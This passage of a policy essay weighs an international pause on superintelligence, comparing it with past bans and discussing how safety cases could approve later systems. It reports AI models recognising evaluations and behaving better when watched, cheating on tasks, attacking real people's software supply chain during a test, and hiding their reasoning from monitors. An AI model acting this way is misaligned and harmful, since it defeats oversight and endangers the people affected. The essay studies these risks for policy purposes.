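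**Ozone-depleting chemicals.** The most successful of these bans protects the ozone layer. In 1987, governments agreed to phase out CFCs, the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying it. Every country eventually joined, and production has almost ended. *The AI Ban We Need* (Miotti, 2025) includes satellite images of the ozone hole growing and then stabilising. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. The ozone layer should recover over most of the world by about 2040.

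| | Usefulness | Ease of hiding | Substitutes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Low for a state with other powerful weapons | Easy | Other weapons | Massive cheating by one member |
| Human cloning | Low | Fairly easy | Other fertility treatments | No confirmed case |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Hard | Protection by a nuclear ally | Four more nuclear states since 1970 |
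| CFCs | High | Hard, because they show up in the air | Other chemicals, within a few years | Almost complete success |
| Superintelligent agents | Enormous, if people can control them | Hard for large training runs, easy for research | Tools and weaker agents, for some purposes | Not yet tried |

Governments have managed to ban a very useful product that they could detect and replace, and have maintained a ban on something easy to hide that few people wanted. Superintelligence combines features that make several other technologies hard to ban. It would be at least as tempting as nuclear weapons. Large training runs are about as conspicuous as a uranium plant, but better algorithms could make training as easy to hide as a biological weapons laboratory. Miotti concedes that monitoring could become impossible within a few years. Tool AI is a partial substitute, less complete than the chemicals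 that replaced CFCs.

A ban on superintelligence would also have to meet a higher standard. The ozone layer can recover despite some illegal factories, and the world has so far survived nine countries having nuclear weapons. Miotti points out that no country has exploded a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945. But if a superintelligence can't be controlled, a single violation could leave no chance to recover. The treaties on biological and nuclear weapons would both have failed by that standard.

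One important difference favours the ban. A Soviet general could expect anthrax to harm the enemy more than his own side, but a government that expected to lose control of a superintelligence would have no use for one. Browne and Miotti both argue that building one is therefore in no state's interest. If leaders everywhere came to believe this, superintelligence might become more like human cloning, which hardly anyone wants to attempt. But the ban would then depend on people continuing to believe that control is impossible. Each success in alignment research would weaken the case for a permanent ban and make cheating more attractive.

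The historical record is also too short to show much about whether a prohibition can be permanent, since all four are less than 60 years old. natezsharpe notes that many successful agreements on dangerous technology date from 1963 to 1975, which may have been an unusually good time for cooperation. He also mentions a much longer attempt at restraint by Japan's Tokugawa shoguns, who restricted foreign trade and technology for more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853 and Japan was too weak to refuse their demands. A ban that left out even one capable country could end the same way.

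### What is left of Carlsmith's argument

A permanent ban needs permanent restrictions almost by definition, but they needn't always be severe. Bans on human cloning, for example, take few people to enforce. Restrictions have to be severe when many people want the forbidden thing and can make it in secret, which is likely to be true of superintelligence unless opinions change a great deal.

There is good evidence that such restrictions are hard to sustain over decades. The Soviet programme shows that a major power can break a treaty on a huge scale while publicly supporting it. The CFC ban shows that bans don't always fail this way, so how hard an AI ban would be to sustain depends on whether inspectors can keep detecting dangerous AI work. There is less historical evidence about whether the restrictions would be dangerous. None of the four bans led to tyranny, but none required governments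 to monitor what computer scientists were thinking about, as a long AI ban might.

It is therefore reasonable to predict that a permanent ban won't be available, especially further into the future, but Carlsmith hasn't shown that this is certain. A civilisation that kept renewing its ban every few decades, as it learned how to enforce it, might go without superintelligence for centuries, even if it could never guarantee the next renewal.

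His claim that never building superintelligence would be a catastrophe, or a serious mistake, is the most open to dispute because it rests largely on values. People who would rather keep a world that humans still run can consistently reject it, as long as they accept the risk of disasters that only a safe superintelligence could prevent.

This dispute makes little practical difference in the next few years. People who want to wait for a safe method, to ban development for 20 years, or to prevent superintelligence from ever existing could all support the same treaty, though they would disagree about how it should end. All three groups have reason to prefer a treaty that lasts until governments decide otherwise, because one that expired after a fixed time would let development resume even if nobody had made it safe. But only those who expect to build superintelligence one day need the treaty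 to specify who can lift the ban and on what evidence.

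## What the time would be used for, and how a pause would end

If a pause is a stage, someone has to use it to make the next stage safer. Today's researchers could work on alignment, or AIs could do most of that work. People could also try to create better researchers first, by enhancing human brains or copying them into software. The table compares these plans and gives rough times, most of them Carlsmith's.

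| Plan | What the pause must permit | How long it might take |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research by people | Experiments on existing models | Very long, if the problem is hard |
| Alignment research by AI agents | Capable models in heavy use | Perhaps a few years |
| Research with a tool such as Scientist AI | Training the tool and running it | Longer than with agents, because people do the experiments |
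| Biological enhancement | Almost no advanced AI | More than a decade |
| Brain emulation | AI help with neuroscience, and chips to run the emulations | Longer than building good AI researchers |

### Research by people and by AIs

Alignment researchers have much more to study than they did in 2023. Amodei, who saw little point in slowing down then, now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Researchers can study these models if they have access to them and enough computing power for experiments. But Carlsmith thinks human researchers are too scarce and too slow to rely on if the problem turns out to be hard.

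He therefore puts more hope in AIs that do the research. A developer could run thousands of copies, each thinking much faster than a person, but they would still have to wait for experiments. Suppose a problem would take people 20 years, with 15 spent thinking and 5 spent waiting for models to train and tests to run. AIs that think 50 times as fast would finish the thinking in under four months, but the project would still take more than five years unless they had more chips.

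This plan doesn't fit the strictest kinds of pause, because regulators would have to leave capable models running on a lot of hardware. Moving computing power from capabilities research to other research would help. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, the share of a company's compute used for other research rises from 4% to 11%. Inspectors would then have to check what the AIs were working on, since an AI that can do alignment research can probably also look for better training methods.

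Lifland doesn't believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even taking into account AI companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI, which he calls "nebulous". If he is right, even a pause that allows automated research would have to last many years.

The AIs that do the research also have to be trustworthy, which is why Bengio and colleagues would rather use Scientist AI than agents. But somebody has to build it first, and training a version as capable as the leading models would probably take more than the 10²⁴ FLOP that the MIRI treaty allows. Governments would therefore have to make an exception for it or delay the pause until it was ready.

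### Creating better researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment needs researchers smarter than today's geniuses. They would use a pause to raise human intelligence, then leave the problem to the enhanced people. Scientists would have to find a method that works, use it, and wait for those people to do the research. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, even if AI helps with the biology. If the method worked only on embryos, the first enhanced researchers would need another two decades or so to grow up. Enhanced researchers would also think at the speed of biological brains, and nobody could copy them.

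A pause for this purpose could forbid nearly all advanced AI, which would make the rules simpler. But the pause would have to last for decades, and Carlsmith doubts that it could.

Enhanced people might seek power too, since money and influence help with most human goals. Carlsmith also asks how society would treat these people and what their existence would mean for everyone else. The enhanced people would probably have to test their ideas on real AI systems eventually, and governments would again have to decide which experiments were safe.

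Whole brain emulation would reproduce in software the features of a brain's structure that matter for thought, closely enough to preserve a person's abilities and motives. Emulated researchers could work as fast as AIs and be as easy to copy, and people would have more reason to trust their motives. Carlsmith thinks scientists are still far from emulating a whole brain, although some studies suggest that a map of a brain's connections may be enough to reproduce some of its behaviour. He cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, so a much larger effort could make a big difference.

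AI could also speed up that work, but brain research depends on slow laboratory experiments, so Carlsmith expects it to take longer than building capable AI researchers. He thinks making those AIs safe is the more promising plan. The two plans might overlap, because partial progress in neuroscience could help engineers build AI that thinks more like a person, which might make its motives less alien even if nobody emulated a whole brain.

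### What a safety case contains

Someone will eventually want to build a more capable system and will have to show that it is safe enough. A safety case for that system would list the ways it could cause a catastrophe, make a claim about each, and give the evidence for it. Reviewers could then challenge the weakest part of the argument.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has this structure, although it covers the company's own models and isn't an application to a regulator. Its section on misaligned AI makes eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide. Another is that a severe, unnoticed fault affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". This claim is based on experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training, the way Anthropic trained these particular models, and the results of its alignment tests.

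Each of these four arguments supports only the conclusion that such a fault is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. For example, if the odds that a model has a hidden fault start out even, and each argument triples the odds of safety, four independent arguments raise those odds to 81 to 1, which leaves about a 1% chance of a fault. If all four depend on the same mistaken assumption, they are worth no more than one argument, and the chance is at least 25%. One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

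The conclusions can also change quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", where the company had previously said "very low". Anthropic says it became less certain after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

### Approving one step at a time

Carlsmith compares the regime he favours to a "responsible scaling policy", a company's promise to meet stricter safety standards as its models become more capable. Under such a regime, each approved generation of AI could help researchers prepare the case for its successor, if they could trust its help.

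A regulator could approve a system in stages. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, argues against relying mainly on tests before release. It recommends that developers release a model in stages, monitor it in use, and renew their authorisation repeatedly. A regulator could then withdraw approval after a bad incident. This suits faults that show up gradually, but it would be little use against a system that behaved well until it was strong enough to resist being switched off.

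Carlsmith also thinks the standard for approval should depend on how well the pause is holding. Suppose a regulator thinks the next system carries a 15% risk of catastrophe today and would carry 10% after another year of research. There is also a 10% chance that a hidden project will build a similar system first, with a 70% risk. Waiting then carries a total risk of

0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 10% = 16%,

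so the regulator should approve the system now. If the chance of being overtaken is only 5%, waiting carries a 13% risk and is the safer choice. A regulator with good inspectors can therefore afford to be stricter. But developers would have a reason to exaggerate how close a hidden project was.

### Judging a rival's safety case

Within one country, a company can show its methods to a neutral regulator without revealing them to competitors. Carlsmith doubts this would work between rival states. If an American developer asked an international body to approve its next model, the body's staff might need to know a great deal about how the developer had trained it. Some of the staff might come from China or secretly work for it. The US would have to assume that China would soon have the methods, and China would have the same worry about its own developers.

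A leak would also shorten the pause. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Carlsmith uses, a hidden project with a tenth of the leader's compute would take about 27 months to match the most advanced model from before the pause. If the project immediately learned of an approved developer's new method for training models with a third as much compute, that time would fall to 14 months.

Evaluators have good reason to examine what a model's training rewarded, because a model can behave well when it recognises a test. The outside evaluators whom Amodei wants inside every frontier company would assess training methods as well as finished models. Those methods are what a rival would most like to have, and testing only the finished model would reveal less about them.

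States could share their methods. Carlsmith thinks they might lose little by doing so if spies would steal the methods anyway, but he expects national security officials to resist, especially in the leading country. He also mentions more neutral evaluators and checks carried out by AI. For example, both sides might give the safety case to an AI in a sealed facility and let it release only a verdict. But they would first have to agree that this AI was competent and had no hidden loyalty to either side, which would require a separate safety case for the AI.

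A ban without exceptions avoids exposing developers' secrets, because inspectors don't need to know how a large model would be trained to confirm that nobody is training one. A dominant country could also approve its own systems and forbid everyone else's, but this would concentrate power in the way Carlsmith fears. He hasn't found a good way for rivals to approve each other's systems, and counts this among the most serious obstacles to a cooperative pause. Sharing safety research seems more manageable to him. It can also reveal secrets, but each developer could argue that its own systems are safe without publishing all of its research.

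### How far the evidence falls short

Even a neutral regulator would struggle to approve a much more capable agent in late 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, published its latest findings in December in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

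One reason is that models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This suspicion is harmful only if it changes how the model behaves. Anthropic's own audit, which examined signals inside the model, linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

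A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to elicit cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when peralice added a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely changed the behaviour of Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

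Suppose a regulator reviewing a safety case thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, and uses a test that catches a dangerous model 90% of the time. If the model passes, that chance falls to about 2%. But if a dangerous model has a 90% chance of recognising the test and behaving well, the test catches it only 9% of the time, and a pass lowers the regulator's estimate only from 20% to just above 18%.

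Failed tests are still informative. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people through their software supply chain during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to think nothing is real. Testing can therefore give a regulator good reasons to refuse a system, but much weaker reasons to approve one.

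Evaluators can also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but this is becoming less useful. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

That leaves interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In principle, it could show what a model is planning even if the model writes nothing down and behaves perfectly in tests. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how models work, but now prioritises research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its tools already help monitor models in use, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google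 DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both teams may well be right to work on what helps soonest, but a regulator who hoped to base approval on a complete account of a model's mechanisms would have to wait longer for one.

### How strict the test should be

No developer could meet a standard of formal proof or broad scientific consensus on this evidence. The advantage of such standards is that companies would find them hard to argue their way around. Carlsmith would rather have regulators weigh the risk of the next step against the harm of further delay. This is sensible in principle, but the result of his test can depend on differences of a percentage point or less a year. With current methods, regulators probably couldn't estimate the risk more precisely than to within ten points, which would leave plenty of room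 for lobbying.

Regulators could get better estimates by testing the evaluators. Engineers could secretly train faults into some models and count how many the evaluators found. If the evaluators found nearly all the faults, including those in models that could recognise a test, then finding none in another model would be much stronger evidence that it had none. This still wouldn't show that the same methods would work on a more capable model.

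The AI Futures Project thinks safety cases are the wrong way to slow AI down now. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), Westover considers a rule under which companies must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before they deploy it, and halt development if they can't. Under this rule, spies could still steal a dangerous model, or the methods for making one, even if the company never deployed it. The rule might also act too late, and Westover compares relying on it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks.

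Westover's main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements under heavy pressure to let progress continue. Companies might then carry on much as before, but with official approval. A promise to stop later would also do less than a halt to convince China that the US was serious.

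As a stopgap, Westover proposes that the US bar companies from using AI models for AI research until the models are six months old, or cut the computing power companies can use for that research, possibly to zero. Governments would then try to agree on an international ban lasting until there is a science of building powerful AI safely.

These are strong objections to using safety cases to decide when to stop development, but weaker ones to using them to decide when to restart it. While development continues, companies can press on after an inconclusive case unless an auditor is brave enough to object, whereas during a ban an inconclusive case would leave the ban in place. Somebody would also have to judge whether researchers had developed the science Westover is waiting for, and it is hard to see how they could do so without something like a safety case.

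In August, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project wrote that a well-run system of approval based on risk would be ideal. It would give companies a reason to agree on safer algorithms even if these were ten times less efficient, and it would give society more time with capable AIs that could help with safety research. But they worried that such subjective judgements would give a malicious or incompetent government a lot of discretion.

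Some people fear that a pause would never end, however sensible the test for ending it. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, the blogger wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment. If a pause broke that momentum, the money would be hard to bring back, and only the slow improvement of computer chips would remain to drive progress. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks the risk of a very long stop is low, because people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters say.

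The falling price of computing supports Grace's argument. If computing kept getting cheaper at its recent rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $17 million after ten years, and a developer wouldn't need an investment boom to pay for it. It is a weaker argument under a treaty like MIRI's, which would also restrict research into better chips. Prices would then fall more slowly, and a restart would depend more on whether governments or investors were willing to pay.
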